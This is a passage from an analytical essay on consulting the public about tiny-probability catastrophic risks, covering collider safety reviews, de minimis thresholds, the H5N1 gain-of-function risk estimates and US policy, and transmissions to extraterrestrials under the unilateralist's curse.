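One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The argument from Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of error overall. Physicists can also overlook an entire physical process, as they did before the Castle Bravo nuclear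 test.

A mistake could also have made the report too pessimistic. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while the true probability could be far higher.

The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, because nobody has good evidence of how large that chance is. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total drops to about two in a billion, or 16 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. They found that even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 was seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within it. They thought assuming a figure that low would be too bold without a further argument.

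That seems too demanding. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make the thing dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about their own bounds, arguing that the odd assumptions that would undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make a collider any more likely to produce strangelets. The 1999 argument about black holes did fail, but physicists found other good reasons to think colliders safe.

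Independent arguments do the most to make a safety case reliable. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, considering first black holes that evaporate, then black holes that cannot lose their charge, and then the evidence from dead stars. But arguments by the same people, using much of the same physics, are not fully independent, so the chance that they all fail is higher than this multiplication suggests.

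### The objection that everything carries some risk

A physicist could accept the formula but object that it would create duties even for trivial acts. Nobody can show that dropping a pencil has no chance of ending the world. Häggström's pedestrian has a greater than one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of starting a global catastrophe, so if tiny probabilities create duties, the pedestrian would have to consult humanity before crossing the street.

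Critics can also defeat any safety argument by inventing a special hypothesis, as Dar and colleagues observed. For example, they could suppose that strange matter stops growing once it reaches the mass of the Earth, so that stars full of it would look normal. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You think he is lying, but however small a chance you give his threat, he can name a number large enough to make paying look sensible. People who had to respond to every such threat could be controlled by whoever told the most frightening story.

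Delay also has risks. Kent admitted that research at RHIC might lead, by some unforeseeable route, to a discovery that saved a great many lives. The chance may be small, but it could easily be larger than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. A society that gave up such discoveries out of caution might be destroyed by something those discoveries would have prevented.

Consultation would also take up people's time. One minute from each of eight billion people adds up to about 15,000 years, or some 190 lifetimes. At Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in 10<sup>12</sup> per year, the collider would cause 0.008 expected deaths a year. Asking everyone would waste thousands of times more human life than the collider would be expected to destroy in a year, and it would also cause needless fear. On this view, physicists who have checked their work carefully should go ahead without consulting everyone.

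This objection is serious, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of tiny risk. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two chances cancel out. The same is roughly true of crossing the street, which might prevent a war as easily as start one. Strangelets are different, because physicists could describe how a collider might make one and what it would do next, whereas leaving the collider off could not produce any.

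That also helps with invented dangers. Theorists had proposed strange matter in print years before anyone worried about RHIC, and critics could examine each condition for a disaster separately, whereas a mugger offers no mechanism or evidence. Still, deciding which mechanisms are plausible takes judgement, and the people best able to judge often want the experiment to go ahead.

The objection also applies only when the probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses Pascal's mugging for advanced AI, where the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Those claims may be wrong, and the objection applies to AI only if they are.

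### Can a probability be too small to count?

A more systematic solution is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Martin Peterson have defended versions of this idea. It fits how people live, since hardly anybody checks the sky for meteorites before going out. It would also let people dismiss the mugger's threat, because the probability that his story is true falls below any sensible threshold, however many victims he threatens.

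Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered a threshold of this type, which Kent calls the asteroid test. An asteroid large enough to cause mass extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and it might kill everyone. Under the test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural one, or much smaller in a stricter version. Kent was not persuaded. He noted that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

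Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people group risks. A one-in-a-million risk might fall below it, but a thousand independent risks of that size add up to about one in a thousand. For RHIC, the bound from Dar and colleagues is 2 in 100 million for the whole ten years, 2 in a billion for each year, and one in 10<sup>19</sup> for each of the planned 200 billion collisions. A laboratory could get below almost any threshold by choosing a small enough unit.

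The natural fix is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything that will follow if the machine is switched on. A laboratory then can't get below the threshold by dividing its risk into small parts, but a hundred laboratories can still each take a risk just below it. A threshold can also lead people to skip cheap precautions. If a one-dollar switch would remove a risk just below the threshold, someone who treats that risk as zero has no reason to buy the switch.

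Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that there is a more basic difficulty than which number to choose. If you were certain to save 1,000 people, you might trade that for a 99% chance of saving 10,000. You might then accept another 1% cut in the chance for ten times as many lives again, and so on. Each trade looks good by itself, but after about 1,375 of them you have only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone, in exchange for an absurdly large number of lives if you succeed.

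The paradox leaves three unattractive options. You can accept the final gamble and give up a certain rescue for an almost certain failure. You can refuse one of the trades and turn down a vastly greater benefit because the odds are very slightly lower. Or you can deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Anyone with a de minimis threshold has to refuse the trade that takes the odds below it.

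Hayden Wilkinson defends taking the gambles that expected value recommends. He argues that rejecting them has consequences that are even harder to accept, such as that a choice between two options may have to depend on distant events that neither option can affect. David Thorstad instead doubts that the stakes are so enormous. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last only about five centuries, so preventing one disaster today saves far fewer future lives than people often claim.

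Builders do not need to wait for philosophers to resolve the paradox, because it depends on stakes that can grow without limit, and the number of people now alive is limited. Among eight billion people, a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction amounts to less than a billionth of a billionth of an expected death. Including 10<sup>16</sup> future people still gives a negligible fraction of one death. Ordinary multiplication is therefore enough to show that the pedestrian can cross the street, without any threshold. The troubling results appear only with far larger estimates of the future population.

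### What a tiny probability excuses

The objection defeats any general duty to stop. A rule against every conceivable risk of extinction would forbid nearly everything, including research that might reduce other risks. By 2008 several lines of evidence strongly supported the LHC's safety, so CERN had no duty to abandon it. RHIC is a less clear case. The theoretical argument for its safety was good, but part of the public argument was wrong, and Kent thought that more research before the full experiment could have greatly reduced the bounds on the risk. Waiting a few months for a corrected review would have done little harm.

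It also defeats a duty to consult everyone about each experiment, because that would use up more life than it could save, but it doesn't rule out smaller consultations. In Cambridge, nine residents spent about 100 hours each on recombinant DNA, or around five weeks of one person's life in total. A similar panel could have considered what risk the public would accept from colliders, for what benefits, and whether future generations should count. It could have set one limit on the combined risk from all such machines over their working lives, so that laboratories couldn't meet it by dividing up the risk. Physicists would still have had to show that they were below the limit, with some allowance for their own mistakes.

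When there is a plausible mechanism for disaster, a low probability barely weakens the builder's duty to explain. A pencil maker doesn't need to write a safety report, but a builder who says that a recognised danger is too improbable to matter needs an argument, and publishing it takes little effort. Publication also improves the argument. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found flaws in the safety case for RHIC because the physicists had published their reasoning. The builder must also tell the public about corrections. In April 2003, Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version of the safety review.

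## Virus experiments and the dispute over who estimates the risk

The physicists who argued about colliders mostly agreed that the danger was small, but disagreed about whether it was small enough to accept. In a later dispute over bird flu, qualified scientists assessed the same type of laboratory work and gave probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

In late 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper on H5N1, a bird influenza virus. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Each team had made a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study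 how influenza spreads among people. Supporters hoped the work would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature before a pandemic began, while critics feared a laboratory accident would start a pandemic.

A pandemic is not clearly an existential risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) points out that a disease could kill everyone only if it reached remote populations, overcame rare genetic resistance and evaded every countermeasure. Its authors, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, assumed that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by virus experiments would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". With eight billion people alive, that adds 800,000 expected deaths to each pandemic. A pandemic that killed more than that would matter more for its ordinary victims than for its chance of causing extinction. But the escape of such a virus would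 still be irreversible.

### Two estimates of the same danger

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre, produced the critics' estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began with American accident records, which listed four infections of staff in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak:

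0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% = 0.12%, which they rounded to 0.1%.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an altered virus would kill 1% to 60% of those infected. With seven billion people alive, that gives a range of about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They printed 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, requires about 17 million (17 million × 0.01% = 1,700). Their highest expected toll was 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be.

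A month later, Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* called the risk negligible. He calculated that in his own laboratory, to which ten people had access, a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years, and he compared this with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years. His multiplication is correct, but the result is not quite the probability of a pandemic, since an infected worker might pass the virus to one other person and no further.

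Seven assumptions separate his figure from the critics' figure, and every one of them lowers the risk.

| Fouchier's assumption | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Only infections with viruses count, at fewer than one a year per 70,000 people with access | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure | 5 |
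| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine after a suspected exposure | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 |
| All seven together | about 40 million |

The factor of 14 is based on the absence of viral infections from the reports. But under the usual statistical rule, zero viral infections in 70,000 person-years is consistent with a true rate of up to three in 70,000. The 70,000 also includes people who had permission to enter a laboratory but may rarely have done so. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded the hours its staff actually worked in high-containment laboratories and found about one infection for every 100 full-time years. That rate is 700 times Fouchier's starting rate, though it covers infections of every kind.

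Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, object that many laboratories in the accident records already vaccinated their staff and treated exposures promptly, so Fouchier counted some of the benefit of these measures twice. They estimate that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They call his factor of 10 for laboratory precautions arbitrary, and Fouchier wrote that he did not know the real figure.

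Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently of one another. But drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. Suppose it is 10%. In one case out of ten, nobody gives the drugs or imposes the quarantine, so the remaining risk is:

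(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/500) ≈ 0.1.

Together, the two measures would cut the risk about tenfold instead of 500-fold, which makes Fouchier's probability about 50 times higher. People can also bypass every precaution by mistake. In three American incidents that came to light in 2014, government scientists moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the chance of an error in Fouchier's model may be greater than the probability he calculated with it. Ord and colleagues raised the same problem about colliders.

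Fouchier's criticisms are still partly valid. The critics applied an average from many kinds of laboratory to one that was probably safer than most, as they partly conceded. He also argued that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to be natural than to come from a laboratory. That is probably true of any single laboratory, but each laboratory adds to the natural risk. If we accept his full tenfold reduction for better precautions but none of his other reductions, the lower end of the critics' estimate is about 170 expected deaths per year of work at one laboratory.

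### Should the person doing the work estimate the risk?

Fouchier knew his laboratory better than any outsider, so excluding people like him from risk assessment would waste what they know. But his estimate relied on his own guesses as well as facts. An inspector can confirm that staff work in pairs, but not that this and the other precautions make infection ten times less likely. When the Manhattan Project's physicists were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. Fouchier called his figures conservative, yet he assumed large reductions in risk that nobody had measured.

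Fouchier also disclosed an interest in the answer. The European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded his research, and he was an inventor on a related patent. In 2011 he had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he thought it unlikely to spread efficiently among people. He may simply have changed his mind, but Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the change also weakens the case for the experiments. If results in ferrets are a poor guide to humans, they are less useful for predicting which natural viruses threaten humans. Fouchier had anticipated this objection in his letter, writing that animal experiments can still reveal basic biology, provided that scientists check the results before applying them to people.

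The critics were not neutral either. Seven months before Lipsitch published the estimate, he and Galvani had argued against the experiments in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). But Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct a full assessment, much as journals ask outsiders to review a paper. They did not ask anyone to treat their numbers as final.

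The NIH then hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to do one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Gryphon put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. Lipsitch and Inglesby had given 0.01% to 0.1% for a single laboratory, so the independent estimate suggests that they were too pessimistic and that Fouchier was much further off in the other direction. Even if 100 laboratories shared Gryphon's lowest figure equally, each one's risk would be thousands of times higher than the highest he calculated. His laboratory may have been safer than the American average, but it is hard to believe it was that much safer.

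Gryphon was not fully independent, since its client funded much of the research it assessed. It also had poor data. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017) describes the records of laboratory failures as incomplete and the resulting estimates as highly uncertain, and says that the benefits of research are even harder to estimate. Outside assessors therefore also have to guess, though they have less reason to choose convenient numbers. Builders should provide the facts about their precautions, and people without a stake should make the uncertain estimates and publish their reasons.

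### Who was heard

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and they later extended it to a year. As before Asilomar, scientists stopped work voluntarily, but this time they had already done the most controversial experiments. Epstein recounts that in December 2012 the NIH presented draft funding rules at a workshop and asked influenza researchers from around the world for their views. This gave the people whose work the rules would restrict an early chance to influence them.

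The rules the government issued in February 2013 required researchers to show, among other things, that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method would answer the same question. Lipsitch and Galvani later based a similar demand on the Nuremberg Code, the principles written after the Second World War for experiments on human beings. The Code also requires each subject's voluntary consent, which nobody could obtain from everyone a pandemic might infect.

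After the 2014 laboratory accidents, the White House paused new federal funding on 17 October for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It promised "a robust and broad deliberative process" before adopting a new policy. The process included two international symposia, Gryphon's assessment, and recommendations from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse.

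Anyone could submit a public comment to the board, and two critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, submitted their article. This was real consultation, because the decision was still open, but it mainly reached people who already followed the subject. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the board's 25 voting members were experts in fields such as microbiology, national security and scientific publishing. Epstein mentions nothing in the process like the panel of residents that Cambridge appointed in 1976. People abroad had even less say, although a pandemic would reach them too. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that countries usually learned of each other's experiments from journals.

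The US health department lifted the pause in December 2017. Under its new rules, officials above the funding agency had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, wanted the government to be more open about these reviews and to publish them before the experiments began.

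### From review to prohibition

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The permanent rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. They prohibit federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of such work, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the rules cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The funding ban also covers creating mirror organisms, so the United States has now done part of what the mirror-life scientists asked of funders.

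The ban depends mainly on what an organism might become, so a laboratory could not escape it just by claiming that accidents there are extremely rare. But researchers themselves must first judge, and state in writing, whether their proposal falls under the policy. Funding agencies check the statements, and borderline projects go to a new independent body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say the policy does not apply. A researcher who lies can lose federal funding for up to five years.

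The independent body must report publicly every year on its recommendations, which informs people but gives them no part in the decisions. Universities and other institutions must also set up their own review groups, and the policy encourages but does not require them to include local residents. The policy does not prohibit privately funded experiments, and the government says prohibiting them would take further legislation.

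The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have set up the new system. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the planned start, and reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the restrictions also impose a risk on people who were not asked, though the government can reverse the restrictions and could not reverse a pandemic.

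### Does informing the public also inform attackers?

Secrecy is better justified here than it was at most laboratories that worried about accidents, because a published method might help someone start a pandemic deliberately. Publication can also be an irreversible step. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that published information is available forever, so it is not enough to ask whether anyone could misuse it today.

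The NSABB faced this problem when US officials asked it to review the two influenza papers in 2011. It recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details that would help someone repeat the work to cause harm. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the board did not want to keep those details from people with a legitimate need for them. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted to recommend full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and 12–6 for the other.

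By then people around the world had been arguing for months about whether the experiments should have taken place, though neither paper had appeared. They knew roughly what the scientists had done and why it might be dangerous, which was enough to form an opinion without the methods. The two rival risk estimates did not depend on the methods either. Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records and the history of pandemics, and Fouchier described his precautions. Accident reports from particular laboratories would have helped settle the argument, and they could have left out how to alter a virus.

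But removing the methods does not remove every danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby report that some supporters thought the most valuable result was proof that such a virus was possible. That proof might be valuable to an attacker too, and a public announcement reveals it even if the methods stay secret. This is a good reason to hold the public discussion before an experiment, when there is no result to reveal.

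Some safety information also has to stay confidential, such as weaknesses in a laboratory's security. Independent reviewers can examine it privately and publish their conclusions, which is roughly the approach the 2026 policy takes. But the policy also lets reviewers omit confidential business information from their public reports. Protecting companies from competitors is a much weaker reason to keep the public uninformed than protecting people from an attack.

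## Messages to other civilisations and the single group that can act alone

Nobody knows whether another civilisation exists or has data on how one would react to a radio message from Earth, whereas Fouchier and his critics had laboratory accident records to argue about. Some scientists fear that a message could attract a hostile species able to destroy us. Several small groups have sent messages anyway, without needing permission from the rest of the world.

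### From Arecibo to private transmitters

On 16 November 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico beamed a message at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message lasted less than three minutes, and its 1,679 binary digits form a picture that includes a human figure and the solar system. *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974* credits the design to Frank Drake of Cornell University, two graduate students and an Arecibo employee, with advice from Carl Sagan and others. Donald Campbell, a Cornell astronomer, later called it "strictly a symbolic event". But the observatory's director at the time said many people took it seriously and worried about hostile aliens, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 50 years ago today, US tried to communicate with extraterrestrials*.

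Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* describes some later senders. In 1983 two Japanese astronomers and a comics magazine celebrating its 15th anniversary used a dish at Stanford University to send drawings to the star Altair. A prompt reply would have arrived by about 2017, and an hour of listening with a Japanese antenna in 2023 picked up nothing. In 1999 and 2003 a Texan start-up called Team Encounter organised the Cosmic Calls, messages sent to several nearby stars from a Soviet-era radar in Crimea. The company later went bankrupt, so it could not pay for any harm the messages caused.

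People in the field call sending messages to other civilisations METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, while SETI is the search for signals from them. Gertz, a critic of METI, writes in *Reviewing METI* that the SETI Institute refused a proposal to transmit, and that Douglas Vakoch then founded METI International to do it. In October 2017 his organisation sent a lesson in mathematics and science from Norway towards Luyten's Star, just over 12 light years away. The lesson should arrive around 2030, and a reply could reach Earth around 2042 at the earliest.

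In 2008, half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the contents of A Message From Earth, but they did not decide whether to send it. The number of possible senders is growing. Shuch (2015) writes in *Who Speaks for Earth?* that many institutions, businesses and individuals can now afford the equipment.

### Appeals and protocols that bind nobody

In February 2015 a group of scientists published a statement against transmitting without consultation, which Elon Musk and the science-fiction writer David Brin also signed. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* quotes its demand for "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sends a message. Associations Now (2015) quotes another passage, which says the decision must rest on "a worldwide consensus". The signatories conflated consultation, which a discussion would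 satisfy, with the stronger requirement of agreement.

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body of space experts, has had a declaration since 1989 that nobody should reply to an alien signal before international consultations. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) quotes a version of a stricter 1995 draft, under which no state should send any communication without consultation or cooperate with anyone who did. This might have worked, because many of the most powerful transmitters depend on governments, but it remained a draft. The academy's SETI committee later passed a resolution in Valencia allowing people to transmit without international consultation. Two prominent members, Michaud and Billingham, resigned, as Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* recounts.

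The latest revision is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It says that after a confirmed detection, SETI researchers should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies, and that "no reply should be sent" until these finish. It leaves the procedure for consulting to a separate agreement. The 1989 declaration did the same, and 37 years later there is still no agreed procedure. A footnote also excludes messages sent before any detection, which includes every message sent so far.

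The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says in its press release that the decision to reply "belongs to all of humanity" and that more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the revision. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses to the main form. Most of the people counted in the press release therefore seem to have been invited to comment but not to have done so.

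None of these documents is legally binding. Garrett and colleagues describe the 1989 principles as voluntary, and the drafting group decided not to ask institutions to sign the new ones. The 2015 statement was only an appeal. Vakoch, quoted by NASA Watch, says there is "no way to enforce" the rule about consulting before replying, and he expects a discovery to set off a "cacophony" of responses. He has a point, and the declaration may make the problem worse because it asks discoverers to publish their data, from which anyone with a transmitter could probably learn where to aim it.

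### Have our signals already given us away?

Brin argues that because nobody knows what other civilisations want or can do, a small group should consult others rather than decide for everyone. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, compares transmitting to shouting in a forest before you know whether it contains tigers. Vakoch answers that other civilisations have probably heard us already. He says in Dorminey's *Hiding From Aliens Is No Longer An Option* that it is too late to hide, because our radio signals constantly leak into space. Brin thinks this leakage is far too weak for anyone to detect.

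In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away the best radio receivers built or under construction could detect Earth's signals after an hour of listening. The last column of the table follows from the fact that a receiver must be four times as sensitive to detect the same signal from twice as far away.

| Signal | Maximum range in light years | Extra sensitivity needed at 100 light years |
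|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar, used to study asteroids and planets | 12,000 | None |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 | 2.4 times |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4 | 625 times |

The radar figure assumes a very narrow signal. The Arecibo message lasted less than an hour and covered a wider band, so the same method gives it a range of about 1,000 light years, far short of M13.

Brin is therefore roughly right about civilisations with our technology. They could barely detect our phone networks from the nearest star, although Sheikh and colleagues think their own figure for phones is probably too low. But SETI researcher Seth Shostak is worried about civilisations advanced enough "to ruin your whole day", which he thinks would be centuries ahead of us. He says our receivers become about 100 times more sensitive each century. At that rate, a civilisation would need to be only about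 140 years ahead of us to detect our phone networks from 100 light years away.

The oldest radio signals from Earth have travelled only about 130 light years in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across, so almost nobody in it can have heard us yet. This does not support Brin's argument much, because a new message travels no faster than the signals that leaked out decades earlier.

A deliberate message therefore adds danger mainly if the recipients could harm us but had not noticed our leakage. That is possible, since a civilisation able to detect a faint signal may not be listening in the right direction. The Arecibo beam was about 5,000 times as strong in the direction it was pointing as the leakage from phone networks. Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* adds that a message aimed at a particular star shows an active interest in whoever lives there. Vakoch's argument also makes transmitting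 harder to justify. If other civilisations already know about us, a message must be meant to change what they do, and nobody knows whether the change would be good for us.

Staying silent could also mean missing the enormous benefits that contact might bring, because if every civilisation listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. Shostak warns that restricting powerful transmissions would "hamstring every future generation". That is a good argument against banning planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids, but it is a weak reply to the 2015 statement, whose signatories objected to intentional messages.

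### The most optimistic group decides

Even if every possible sender is careful and well-meaning, having many senders is a problem because each can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that sending a message would in fact do more harm than good. Ten groups have transmitters, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that a message would be beneficial. Each group then has a 90% chance of holding back, and the chance that at least one of them transmits is:

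1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65%.

If N groups each independently have a probability p of mistakenly sending a message, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is 10%, that chance rises from 10% with one group to 88% with 20. As transmitters become cheaper, more groups can afford one, so a mistaken message becomes more likely even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

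The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same articles and experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance will be lower than 65%. The calculation also does not show that sending a message is harmful. If a message would be beneficial, having many possible senders makes it more likely that one is sent.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the harm is clearer. Many people in the mid-19th century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and the restraint of the others made no difference once a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

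Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replies that society often handles the problem already. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely pass it on, because later tests will probably reveal the side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI falls into all three categories. Messages to other civilisations also fit his description quite well. Gertz points out that medical experiments need an ethics board's approval, but astronomers face no such review.

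### Conformity and dissent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias that the curse creates. The principle also applies to people who could block an action alone.

They describe three ways to do this. First, the groups can share their evidence and reasoning. Second, each group can lower its own estimate of the benefit, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, where winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less. A group about to transmit should ask why the others have not done so. In one of their examples, when two groups could act, a group should do so only if the benefit it expects exceeds 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates. When four could act, the expected benefit should exceed the full typical error. Third, each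 group can keep its opinion but leave the decision to a law, a vote or a chosen person. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, though it would not protect anyone from that person's mistakes.

If the groups vote, somebody has to decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider votes among those able to act, but they admit this could skew the result. People who think transmitting is dangerous do not build transmitters, so a vote among transmitter owners would leave out most sceptics and nearly everyone the message might endanger.

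One objection to the principle of conformity is that it would also have stopped some good acts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if past innovators and dissidents had followed the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the principle on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg.

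Ellsberg's case also differs from that of a transmitter owner in ways that favour the principle. He gave the public information it could use to judge the war for itself, and keeping quiet would have done harm while the war went on. A transmitter owner who sends a message decides for the public, and would usually lose little by waiting. It would be reasonable to protect people who publish unpopular arguments for sending messages, while asking them not to send any on their own authority.

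Requiring consensus would create the opposite curse, because the most pessimistic group could veto a message for everyone. If each of the UN's 193 member states had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking a beneficial message, the chance of at least one blocking it would be about 86%. This is a good reason to prefer the 2015 statement's demand for discussion to its demand for consensus.

### Who could speak for humanity?

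Steven Dick, a former NASA chief historian, says in the National Space Society's *METI International Special* (2017) that both sides agree some consultation should come before a message. They disagree about at what level it should happen. Hatfield and Trueblood compare four possible decision-makers: scientists, politicians, voters in a referendum, and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen at random to resemble the wider population.

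Scientists can say how far a signal will travel, but they have no special knowledge of what aliens want. Governments can negotiate through the UN, but some do not represent their own people well. A world referendum would reach the most people. Hatfield and Trueblood think it would be difficult but not impossible, since 614 million people voted in India's 2019 election. But whoever wrote the question would have a lot of influence over the answer. A citizens' assembly is cheaper and gives its members time to learn, but most people would have no part in it. In a poll of 2,000 British adults that Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned, only 11% chose an assembly as the best way to decide on a reply to aliens.

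The same poll suggests that a vote would not necessarily stop transmission, which gives supporters of METI less reason to fear asking the public. When asked how they would vote on replying to a message from aliens, 56% of respondents said they would vote to make contact and 13% said they would vote against it. However, the poll covered only Britain, and the question was about replying to a message rather than sending the first one.

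### Deciding without a probability

CERN could publish a safety report because its physicists could reason from evidence about cosmic rays and old stars. Nobody could write such a report for a message to another civilisation, because there is no comparable evidence. One person might put the chance that a message leads to extinction at one in a billion and another at one in a million, and no evidence favours either estimate or rules out a much higher or lower one.

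A ban on sending messages until scientists have measured the risk might never end. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues formally that only detecting another civilisation could settle whether messages are dangerous. Even detection might not be enough, because the civilisation could hide its intentions. But being unable to put a probability on the danger does not show that a message is safe. Unlike dropping a pencil, sending a message could plausibly end the world, because somebody hostile might receive it. It could also bring great benefits, and we have no way of telling which is more likely.

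Consultation is more important because nobody can calculate the risk of sending a message. People have some reason to defer to experts who can calculate a risk, but here Brin himself says that "opinion rules", and a transmitter owner's opinion about alien motives is worth no more than anybody else's. A duty to inform does not depend on knowing the odds. Senders could announce the target, power and date of a transmission a few years ahead and publish the best arguments on both sides.

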